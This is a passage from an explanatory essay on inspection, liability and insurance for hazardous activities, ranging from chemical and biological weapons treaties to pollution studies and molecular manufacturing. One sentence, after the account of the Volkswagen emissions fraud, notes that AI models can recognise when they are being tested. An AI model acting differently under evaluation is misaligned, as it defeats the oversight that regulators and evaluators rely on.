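Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). By 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything declared, but President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). His forces attacked civilians with sarin in 2017, and the Douma attack in 2018 involved chlorine.

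The inspectors suspected early on that the declaration was false. From 2014 they reported 26 gaps and inconsistencies in it, of which only seven had been resolved, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Under Assad, they could show that Syria's account was inconsistent but could not find what was missing. In April 2021 the other members responded by suspending Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). A government fighting a civil war for its survival had little reason to care about losing these rights.

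Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government began helping the inspectors. According to *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026), the inspectors recovered more than 70 undeclared rockets and bombs in May 2026, along with sarin ingredients and mixing equipment. Some of the rockets were the type that carried sarin to Ghouta. Inspectors needed a change of government to get full access in Syria, just as they had needed a military defeat in Iraq.

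Cooperation did not solve every problem. In January 2026, after months of waiting for safe conditions, an OPCW team went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but somebody had removed them a month earlier. Syrian officials, who had been advised to keep the cylinders in place, said a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them, and have opened an investigation. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the old programme. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible.

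The work has still made progress. Members restored Syria's vote in July 2026, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Some chemicals are so common, or have such ordinary uses, that finding them proves little. Waterworks and factories everywhere use chlorine, so a stock of it is not evidence of a weapons programme. Tear gas is lawful for police but banned as a weapon of war, and the OPCW has no right to inspect stocks of it regularly. Laboratories have confirmed one kind of tear gas in three sets of samples from the front line in Ukraine. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that a toxin called epibatidine had poisoned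 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Chemists have made it since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers. Inspecting declared factories would be unlikely to prevent the use of any of these chemicals as weapons.

### A biological weapons treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and medicines. The work stayed secret despite Biopreparat employing tens of thousands of people. Soviet scientists explored combinations of anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola, according to *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological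 Threats* (Hughes, 2007).

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took the hospital records. Liability could not help the families because they did not know what had caused the deaths, and the responsible state controlled the courts. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

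It is uncertain whether inspectors would have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. In January 1991, after a senior Biopreparat scientist had defected to Britain, the Soviet government let British and American experts tour four institutes. The visitors saw chambers for testing clouds of microbes and left convinced that the institutes were working on weapons. Their hosts insisted the work was defensive, and the tour could not settle the matter. Outsiders learned most of what they knew from defectors.

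Inspectors in Iraq had more success in 1995 because they could compare the country's imports with its civilian needs. Iraq maintained that its Al Hakam plant made animal feed, but trade records showed that the country had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrient used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Under pressure, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents. Inspectors would have no such records for a country that made its own nutrient.

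### The inspection protocol that failed

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, as Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained the decision in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

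Mahley argued that the chemical treaty was the wrong model for biological inspections. A limited number of plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and inspectors can recognise these plants because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. An undeclared plant of this kind is suspicious in itself. In biology, almost any facility of some size could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would have visited a few sites chosen almost at random, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating.

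Suspicious equipment is stronger evidence of a weapons program when innocent sites rarely have it. Suppose, for illustration, that one site in 1,000 works on weapons, and inspectors find suspicious equipment at 90% of those sites. If 5% of innocent sites have the same equipment, only about 2% of all sites with it are working on weapons. If just one innocent site in 10,000 has it, the figure is about 90%. An undeclared uranium enrichment plant is close to the 90% case, while a large fermentation tank near a collection of dangerous microbes is closer to the 2% case.

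Detection becomes harder as a technology becomes more general and more people own the equipment for legitimate purposes. Biological weapons pose a further difficulty because their maker can destroy a stock of microbes before an inspection and regrow it from a small sample, whereas 25 kilograms of enriched uranium would take a great deal of work to replace. Inspection works best when the dangerous use depends on something scarce, which is one reason proposals for monitoring AI often focus on advanced chips.

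The United States also objected that visits would expose trade secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal how large a market its owner expects, and its equipment layout can reveal why it produces more cheaply than its rivals. The draft let companies shield such information, but Mahley replied that inspectors might still infer it and that a company that shielded too much would look guilty. This objection seems weaker than the one about detection, since chemical companies already accept inspections with similar protections.

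Biodefence, the development of vaccines and other protection against biological attack, raised a more difficult problem. Defensive laboratories handle the same microbes as weapons laboratories and may run some of the same experiments. Requiring governments to declare all of this work might show an attacker where their defences were weak, but if some of it were exempt, a government could hide a weapons programme among the exemptions.

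In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called the American decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. An editorial in the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2001) argued that routinely declaring the location and general nature of lawful biodefence work would reassure other governments. If they learned of the work from a press leak, some might use it to justify prohibited work of their own. Declarations would have this benefit even if inspectors caught nobody, which Mahley's argument about detection does not address.

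The talks might have failed even without the American decision, because some countries were demanding an end to export controls on biotechnology as part of the deal. In December 2001 the United States proposed abolishing the negotiating group, and members suspended their review conference on its final day, according to the Acronym Institute.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. A support office with a handful of staff and a budget of roughly $2 million a year collects annual reports from members, though many do not file them. In 2022 members set up a working group to consider verification again, among other subjects. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a result.

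## Pollution and workplace safety: measured effects of lawsuits and inspections

Secret weapons programmes are too few to measure statistically how well inspection works. Pollution and workplace injuries are common enough that economists can compare firms that faced a lawsuit or an inspection with similar firms that didn't. Finding similar firms is hard because lawyers and inspectors tend to target firms that already have problems, and a simple comparison would make it look as if they caused those problems. The best studies therefore use a court ruling, a new law or a lottery that changed the exposure of some firms, but not others, to lawsuits or inspections.

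### Moving hazardous work to small firms

The calculation for the judgment-proof firm treated its assets as fixed. In practice, a company can limit the assets it exposes to lawsuits, for example by leaving its most dangerous work to a small firm that a lawsuit would bankrupt. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for evidence of this in the United States. They focused on hazards that take many years to make workers ill, because a small firm may have closed by the time the claims arrive.

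American liability rules changed in the early 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins used regressions to study which industries small firms entered between 1967 and 1980, and linked the new rules to substantial changes in the entry of small corporations into risky sectors. They concluded that companies shedding dangerous work may be a significant problem. The evidence is indirect because they counted small firms rather than spin-offs. Heavier liability can also draw small firms into an industry through ordinary competition, even if all of them could pay their debts.

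*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later study of toxic releases, reports partly different results. It uses differences between state cleanup laws, some of which imposed strict liability on polluters. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, but this result appears only if the analysis allows for a state's spill record possibly influencing which law it adopts. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, although their number did not necessarily grow.

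The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) collected press reports of how the industry reacted. Some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies that each owned a single ship. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and to bear the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers in the US trade in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. The Act can't explain the whole increase, because most of that period came before it.

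These studies cast doubt on the assumption that a firm's assets are fixed, which weakens the case for liability. Van ’t Veld and colleagues show that if large firms are no better than small ones at production or at preventing accidents, liability gives small firms a cost advantage, because they can leave more of the damages unpaid. A legislature that raises damages may therefore shift the work to the firms least able to pay them.

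### When parent companies stopped paying for cleanups

A large company can also keep dangerous work in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) studied what happened when American courts made this safer for the parent company. Under the federal Superfund law of 1980, polluters must pay to clean up toxic sites, which costs an average of $43 million for each site on the national priority list. If a subsidiary goes bankrupt before paying, the government may try to collect from the parent.

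Until 1998, federal courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary's pollution. In some regions, a parent had to pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. In others, it usually had to pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance through fraud. The Supreme Court then ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent is liable as an operator only if it runs the polluting plant itself. The ruling gave parents in the stricter regions protection that parents elsewhere mostly already had.

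Akey and Appel compared plants in the two sets of regions from 1994 to 2003, using reports that plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their sample covers 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each, and their main tests compare plants that belong to the same parent. After the ruling, toxic waste released into the ground rose by 5–9% in the regions where parents had gained protection, relative to the other regions. It did not rise in this way at plants without a parent company.

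The plants did not produce detectably more or hire more people, but they made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Both effects were concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries. This fits the theory well, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay.

The pollution figure has since come into question. Nearly 85% of the observations show no ground pollution, and zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logs. On that scale, an increase from zero to one pound of waste counts as much as an increase from 1,000 pounds to about 2,000. The 5–9% is also a percentage of the average logarithm, not of the waste itself.

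Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, re-ran the simplest of the pollution tests on the original data using Poisson regression, which can handle zeros without adding anything to them. The statistically significant increase became a decrease of about 5% that was far from significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 25%, so the new estimate does not rule out the original finding. The original method's weakness is common in economics. Fitzgerald, Adema and Fiala found that 38% of published test statistics from calculations of this kind would shrink if the researchers had used either larger or smaller units.

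The finding about prevention doesn't depend on the logarithm, because it is based only on whether a plant made a process change. Plants did so in about 5% of cases, so a drop of 15–17% is less than one percentage point. The share of subsidiaries with high-risk credit scores also rose, by about one percentage point from an average of 4.3%. It is therefore fairly clear that protected parents let their subsidiaries take more risk, but much less clear how much extra pollution this caused. Akey and Appel say their setting doesn't allow them to judge rigorously whether society ended up worse off.

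### Making drillers prove they can pay

If firms are careless because they can't pay for the damage they cause, a government can require proof that someone will pay. An oil driller, for example, can buy a bond, which is a guarantee from an insurer or a bank to cover the cleanup if the driller doesn't. Texas began requiring bonds from every driller in 2002, and *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measured the effects.

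Many Texas drillers are tiny. In the years before the bond requirement, four-fifths of them had annual revenue below about $1.05 million, and the smallest fifth took in less than $27,000. When a well runs dry, the owner is supposed to plug it so that oil, gas and brine don't leak out. A tiny firm could pump the last of the oil and disappear, leaving the state with an unplugged "orphan" well. The new bonds ranged from $25,000 to $250,000, depending on how many wells the firm had.

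The staggered timing of the bond requirement helped Boomhower separate the bonds' effect from other changes in the oil business. Each driller had to post its bond when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month the state had assigned. Firms with different renewal months looked alike, so Boomhower could compare drillers that already had bonds with drillers that didn't need them yet.

Boomhower estimates that the requirement added about five percentage points to the share of firms leaving the industry, which would have been about 10% in a normal year. In the first year, 28% of the smallest fifth of firms left, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. The smaller firms that stayed cut their output by about 5%. The number of wells orphaned by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about three, and violations of state rules fell by about 23%.

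According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, violations of water protection rules dropped noticeably among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones. The small drillers with the worst records left the market. This is the strongest field evidence for the judgment-proof theory, because the firms that could already pay had no reason to change and didn't.

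The study can't separate two explanations for the improvement. Bonded firms had more to lose, but insurers also set premiums according to a driller's finances and safety record, which may have screened out bad operators. Because insurers have to assess the risk of each well and driller, a bond can sometimes cost more in total than plugging the well would. Requiring bonds may also drive out some small firms that would have plugged their wells. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The rest was expensive to produce and may have cost society more than it was worth.

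Bonds also have to be large enough to cover cleanup. *Managing Environmental Liability* compares required bonds with what 13 states had spent on plugging orphan wells. In 11 of those states, the bonds would not cover the average cost. The United States has more than two million unplugged wells, and ProPublica reports state estimates that plugging them would cost $151.3 billion, far more than the states have available.

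Owners have meanwhile found a way around the problem, similar to the one Ringleb and Wiggins suspected, by selling their wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracked sales of American oil and gas wells. Owners sell low-revenue wells especially often, and tend to sell them to low-revenue firms. The wells then produce about as much as similar wells that weren't sold, but the new owners are less likely to plug them.

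Utah now requires larger bonds from companies with many low-producing or at-risk wells, according to EDF's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Texas legislators had passed a bill requiring firms to plug wells inactive for at least 15 years, with enforcement to begin in September 2027. A rule like this lets officials act before a well leaks or its owner goes bankrupt.

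### Insurers and leaking fuel tanks

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which rust and leak into the groundwater. Federal rules require owners to show that they can pay for a cleanup. Many states made this easy by setting up public funds that paid the bills and charged owners about the same whether their tanks were new or decades old.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that neither fines after a leak nor safety rules worked well for underground fuel tanks. Small stations could go bankrupt instead of paying, and regulators had too few staff to check every site. A private insurer could help with both problems by paying for leaks and charging more to cover tanks likely to leak.

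A companion study by Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, measured this effect. Michigan's public fund ran out of money in 1995, and tank owners there had to turn to private insurers. Using 14 years of data, the study found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20% compared with nearby tanks that stayed under a public fund. This prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved over $400 million in cleanup costs. Owners replaced or closed old tanks before they leaked because insuring them had become expensive.

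The result supports Shavell's point that insurance need not make people careless if the insurer can observe the risk. Tanks are a favourable case because an insurer can learn most of what it needs to know from a tank's age and construction. Some of the drop may also reflect underreporting, since researchers can count only reported leaks, and an owner whose premium could rise after a leak has more reason not to report it than an owner whose state will pay.

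### Sending inspectors at random

California's worker-safety agency picks some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. It used workers' compensation claims to measure injuries.

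Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales at the inspected firms, and no increase in business failures. They estimated savings of about $355,000 per inspection, many times the $20,000 cost of a visit in the earlier example. The estimates are imprecise because the study covered only 818 workplaces, and the fall in the injury rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to more than 15%.

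A larger study found almost the same effect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a federal programme that also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. They estimate that inspectors could have prevented about twice as many by using a statistical model to choose which workplaces to visit.

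Inspections clearly did some good here, but the economic theory doesn't easily explain why. In the theory, firms are careful because they might be inspected, so a firm that knew the odds would already have taken all worthwhile precautions, and a visit assigned by lottery shouldn't change much. These firms improved after they were inspected, which suggests that they had underestimated the chance of a visit or hadn't noticed the hazards. The second explanation would support Shavell's argument that regulation helps when officials know more about a risk than the firm does.

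The 9.4% estimate also excludes any effect of the threat of inspection. Workplaces not selected in the lottery knew that an inspector might still come, and if that made them safer too, the programme's full benefit is larger.

More inspections do not always help this much. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) describe an experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, covering 960 industrial plants. The regulator greatly increased its visits to a randomly chosen group of plants, and had to assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly better than the rest. Officials already concentrated on the plants they suspected most, visiting some ten times a year, and the extra visits turned up fewer extreme violators. The researchers estimate that a visit the officials chose reduced pollution three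 times as much as a random one.

In the earlier example of 10,000 sites, inspectors chose which sites to visit at random. The Gujarat result suggests that real inspectors can do considerably better than that if they have some idea of who is breaking the rules, but with a general-purpose technology they may have very little idea.

### Auditors whom the polluter pays

Gujarat also requires many plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution and reports it to the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a violation may not be hired again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested how much this conflict of interest mattered.

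Researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group carried on as before. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was in violation. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

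The plants' response supports the assumption that firms reduce harm when they expect to be caught. But the experiment undermines another of the theory's assumptions, that inspectors report what they find. The calculations for the 10,000 sites accounted for violations that firms hid from inspectors, but not for violations that inspectors hid from the state. Because the researchers changed several things at once, nobody can tell from this experiment whether the random assignment, the fee or the repeat measurements had the largest effect. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

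An insurer that competes for customers could face the same conflict of interest, but less severely, because unlike an auditor, it has to pay if it overlooks a leaking chimney.

### Better behaviour on test days

Even accurate measurements can mislead if people know when they will be taken. For years, the EPA let many American air monitors run only one day in six, on dates it published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images to estimate particle levels near these monitors on both monitored and unmonitored days.

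The air was about 1.6% dirtier on days when the monitors were off. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so the monitors' six-day schedule is the most likely explanation. The gap was widest when a city was in danger of breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local officials helped reduce pollution on those days.

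The average gap of 1.6% is small, and satellites measure particles less directly than ground instruments do. But the finding shows that people paid close attention to the odds of detection, as the theory assumes, and took precautions only when those odds were high. A predictable schedule therefore improves safety less than the same number of surprise visits would. It also makes the air on unmonitored days look cleaner to regulators than it is.

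Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars to cheat American emissions tests. Regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, where a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds with the car on rollers. The software detected the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

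Repeating the official test would never have revealed this. In the earlier calculations, a visit still uncovered 30% of well-hidden violations, but for these cars the figure was zero. The fraud came to light after researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. California's regulators followed up with their own tests, while Volkswagen gave false explanations for more than a year before admitting the fraud in September 2015.

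The regulators had seen this tactic before. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines settled with the US government over engines that ran cleanly in the official test but not on the motorway. Inspectors who rely on a standard test have to assume that somebody will design a product specifically to pass it. The same problem arises with AI models that can recognise when they are being tested.

The affair has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, damages, repairs and other expenses, and the company survived, so it was not judgment-proof. The risk of such a bill did not deter the people responsible, presumably because they didn't expect anyone to find out. People who breathed the fumes could hardly have traced their illnesses to a particular make of car, and the owners thought they had bought clean cars. The owners could sue only after somebody outside the company had measured the exhaust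 on the road, so in this case liability depended on a kind of inspection.

### Rare and enormous harms

All of this evidence comes from harms that happen often enough to count. The hypothetical $10 billion plant had a 2% chance of an accident each year, or 1% with proper care. If inspections did achieve that reduction, researchers would need about 4,600 plant-years of data, half with inspections and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. With 100 plants, that would take 46 years, and the data would include about 70 accidents that each did $10 billion of harm. For the plant that could do $100 billion of harm, with a tenth of the risk, they would need ten times as many plant-years, which would include the same number of accidents.

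Researchers can count smaller things instead, such as minor injuries or broken rules, but these may have little to do with disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. Guardrails and hard hats prevent falls and bruises, but they don't stop a tower from being overfilled with flammable liquid. Similarly, if inspections reduce workers' compensation claims by 9%, they may reduce the risk of explosions by more or less than that.

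Firms and insurers can also estimate the odds of harms that happen often. Michigan's insurers could price coverage for old tanks because thousands of tanks had already leaked, at an average cleanup cost of roughly $130,000. Texas drillers could buy bonds because issuers were willing to guarantee the cost of plugging abandoned wells. No insurer has comparable records for a catastrophe that has never happened, and few could guarantee payment of the damages. The studies of bonds and insurance show that firms behave better when they are made able to pay for the harm they cause, but the studies offer no evidence about harms for which this isn't possible.

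The effects found for parent companies and small drillers probably run in the same direction for larger harms, since a firm that can avoid paying for a $43 million cleanup can avoid even more of a $10 billion one. We can only guess how much more careless this would make firms. The evidence on concealment may carry over better, because firms can exploit a predictable schedule or a recognisable test just as easily when the stakes are high. But the firms in these studies wanted to save money and had no wish to cause harm. None of the studies measured how well inspectors or lawsuits restrain people who mean to cause a disaster.

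## Molecular manufacturing: sealed laboratories, inspectors and insurance

Molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products atom by atom with programmable machines, does not exist. Engineers and lawyers have nevertheless argued since the 1980s about how to control it, because they feared accidents and weapons whose damage no court could put right. Their plans are untested, so we can judge them only by their reasoning and by what happened with other technologies.

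### The imagined hazard

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea of molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Its central machine is the assembler, a molecule-sized device that would fix atoms or small molecules in place under computer control. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), Drexler now describes something more like a desktop factory full of such devices, which would build objects from data files much as a 3D printer does. The raw materials would be common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen.

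A single device would be too slow to be useful. Drexler hopes for about a million operations a second, but a kilogram of carbon contains roughly 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a device that placed them one at a time would need more than a trillion years. Making a one-kilogram object in under three hours, another of Drexler's targets, would take about five million billion devices working at once. The obvious way to get that many is to have the devices build more devices. Eighty doublings would turn one into about a trillion trillion. If each doubling took just under three hours, as Drexler suggests for whole production systems, this would take about nine days, given enough material and energy.

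The idea of machines that copy themselves led to the fear of "grey goo", tiny machines that consume the living world to make more of themselves. Drexler maintains that this could not happen by accident, because somebody would have to design the machines to do it, and he considers other risks more likely. GiveWell guesses that the most worrying products would include new kinds of drones and easily made centrifuges for enriching uranium. Such centrifuges would undermine nuclear inspections, which rely on enrichment plants being large and rare.

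The bookkeeping that nuclear inspectors use would also fail for self-copying assemblers, because a thief would need to steal only one, and it would be too small to see without a microscope.

### What laboratories can do now

In 2015 GiveWell found no scientific consensus on whether molecular manufacturing is possible even in principle. The US National Academy of Sciences had concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems might achieve, and Britain's Royal Society had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that they were possible.

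Researchers have since made progress in controlling where single atoms go. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) presented a microscope technique from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company. Specially made molecules touch a chosen spot on a silicon crystal and either leave an atom behind or take one away. The company's *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports using the technique to add carbon atoms and remove silicon atoms. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) reports small carbon structures, but describes building extended ones reliably as a key challenge.

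Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have built an AI system that moves single molecules to make custom materials (AZoNano, *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom*, 2026). The system spent more than 25 hours on one structure (Adrien, *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*, 2026). None of this equipment can copy itself. Ventura is enthusiastic about the field but calls the molecular factory a long-term goal (*Engines of Creation at 40*, 2026).

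### Drexler's sealed laboratories and active shields

Drexler hoped to contain the hazard mainly through engineering. *Engines of Creation* proposed sealing assemblers in a tiny laboratory that only information could leave. In *Unbounding the Future*, Drexler and colleagues (1991) explain that this might work because a centimetre of wall around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across is like a wall kilometres thick around a person, and a spark of static electricity could incinerate the contents. A researcher in Texas could run experiments over a network in a sealed laboratory in Maine, even on something deliberately dangerous. The laboratory would keep its customers' work secret, and the authorities would hold it responsible for letting only information out.

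In the economists' terms, a sealed laboratory is a barrier, like Shavell's fence around a reservoir. Barriers usually get in the way of innocent people too, but this one would let them do almost any small experiment, provided they didn't take what they made out of the laboratory.

Drexler also proposed the active shield, a network of defensive machines that would find and destroy hostile ones. It would act automatically because an attack might be over in minutes or even seconds. Drexler and colleagues assumed that somebody would eventually evade any regulation or treaty, and they saw regulation chiefly as a way to gain time for building defences.

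### Forrest's four phases

David Forrest wrote *Regulating Nanotechnology Development* (1989) for a course on law and technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper sets out a timetable based on these two inventions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists it after Drexler's book among the first discussions of safeguards for machines that copy themselves.

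Forrest rejected a worldwide ban. Researchers could easily hide the work in small laboratories, so verifying a ban would be nearly impossible. So many fields might lead to an assembler that governments would have to ban a large part of science. And if only the democracies stopped the work, a country without a free press might build an assembler first. Forrest therefore proposed supervising the work, with more or less supervision depending on which defences existed.

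The first phase lasts until someone builds an assembler, which has still not happened thirty-seven years after Forrest wrote. During this phase, developers and officials are meant to write safety standards, tighten security as the breakthrough approaches, and have a regulator at work before it comes. Forrest cited estimates that the first assembler would arrive between 2000 and 2030, and wanted most of the rules ready within ten years.

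The second phase runs from the first assembler to the first sealed laboratory and needs the closest supervision. Anyone who wants to make a machine that could copy itself in nature, or greatly alter its surroundings on its own, must notify the regulator first or face civil and criminal penalties. Forrest borrowed this rule from the American law on toxic chemicals. Resident inspectors work at the most critical development centres, and roving inspectors visit the others. Forrest wanted inspectors to work in teams, earn good pay and move periodically between sites to make them harder to corrupt. A special tax on profit-making developers could help pay for the inspectors.

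Evidence from other fields supports several of these details. Gujarat's pollution auditors reported far more honestly when the plants they audited did not choose or pay them. Resident inspectors would also avoid the kind of long gaps between visits that Iraq planned to exploit.

Forrest worried more about theft than accidents. An escaped assembler would be unlikely to do much harm unless somebody had designed it to work outdoors, but a thief could misuse its products. Guards therefore mattered at least as much as safety checks in this phase.

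Some products could go on sale even then. Existing agencies would review products, such as a pocket supercomputer, that contained no assemblers. A specialised agency would review machines that could make only one kind of thing, such as food. Products containing self-copying assemblers would probably have to wait.

In the third phase, sealed laboratories are widely available and anyone can experiment in them, so the close monitoring of developers ends. A finished design must still pass a safety review before one of a few heavily guarded facilities builds it with an unsealed assembler. Forrest thought these facilities should operate like public utilities, because their owners could otherwise monopolise almost every product.

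The fourth phase begins when an active shield is in place. People can then own assemblers outside sealed laboratories, most of the controls lapse, and markets and courts take their place. If runaway machines did local damage before the shield stopped them, a court could use the safety standards to help decide whether their developer had been negligent. Forrest also wondered whether lawsuits would become rare, since assemblers might repair injuries so cheaply that few claims would be worth making.

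Forrest distinguished two kinds of safety standard. A performance standard sets a required result, such as that no assembler may copy itself for more than 20 generations. A specification standard prescribes the means, such as a counter built into the hardware. Inspectors can check for a counter more easily than they can check how a machine will behave, but requiring a particular counter discourages better designs. Forrest therefore wanted performance standards first, and specification standards once developers had tried various designs.

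Small laboratories that can hide from a ban can also hide from inspectors, a problem Forrest only partly resolved. Forrest expected most firms to obey the notification rule and suggested a separate task force to look for secret projects. Sealed laboratories would help more, because people who can do an experiment lawfully have little reason to do it in secret. But sealed laboratories would not yet exist in the second phase, and people who want a weapon would still have a reason to work in secret, because they would need to get it out of the laboratory.

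Military programmes would pose a similar problem. Forrest expected governments to spend heavily on them, and noted that the federal government had a poor record of regulating itself, for instance in biological defence research. One suggested remedy was an independent agency whose staff had security clearances.

### A bill nobody could pay

Forrest explained in a footnote why strict liability could not replace regulation. No developer could pay for a destroyed biosphere, so in theory strict liability would deter everyone from developing the technology. And if an accident destroyed civilisation, nobody would be left to collect damages.

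One of these arguments implies that liability would deter too much, because even a tiny chance of such a bill would outweigh any profit, while the other implies that it would deter nobody. Too little deterrence is the more likely problem, because a judgment-proof firm has no financial reason to treat the end of the biosphere as worse than bankruptcy, so it may well go ahead.

Even a partial incentive can lead a firm to spend money on safety. Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a runaway release from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. A firm that stood to lose $3 billion would pay up to $3 million a year for it. The safeguard is worth vastly more than that to everyone else, but $3 million would buy many locks and counters. Forrest makes nearly the same point in the main text, describing the worth of the biosphere as "price enough to insure significant caution".

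If the biosphere really were at stake, however, the law would add little to that caution, because developers who destroyed it would lose their firms and their lives anyway. Liability adds something only when courts still function after an accident, for example if machines like the steel-eating termites that Forrest imagined ruined one town's bridges. Where the same precautions prevent small and large escapes, a firm that fears paying for a ruined bridge also protects the biosphere to some extent. So Forrest was right that strict liability can't replace inspection of assemblers, but this is no reason to do without liability.

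Supporters of free markets welcome the deterrent effect. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *End Subsidies for Nanotechnology* argues that dangerous ventures nobody will insure should scare off investors, and that subsidies and legal immunity weaken this check. Even without them, the check is weak, because shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much harm the venture does.

### The Foresight Guidelines

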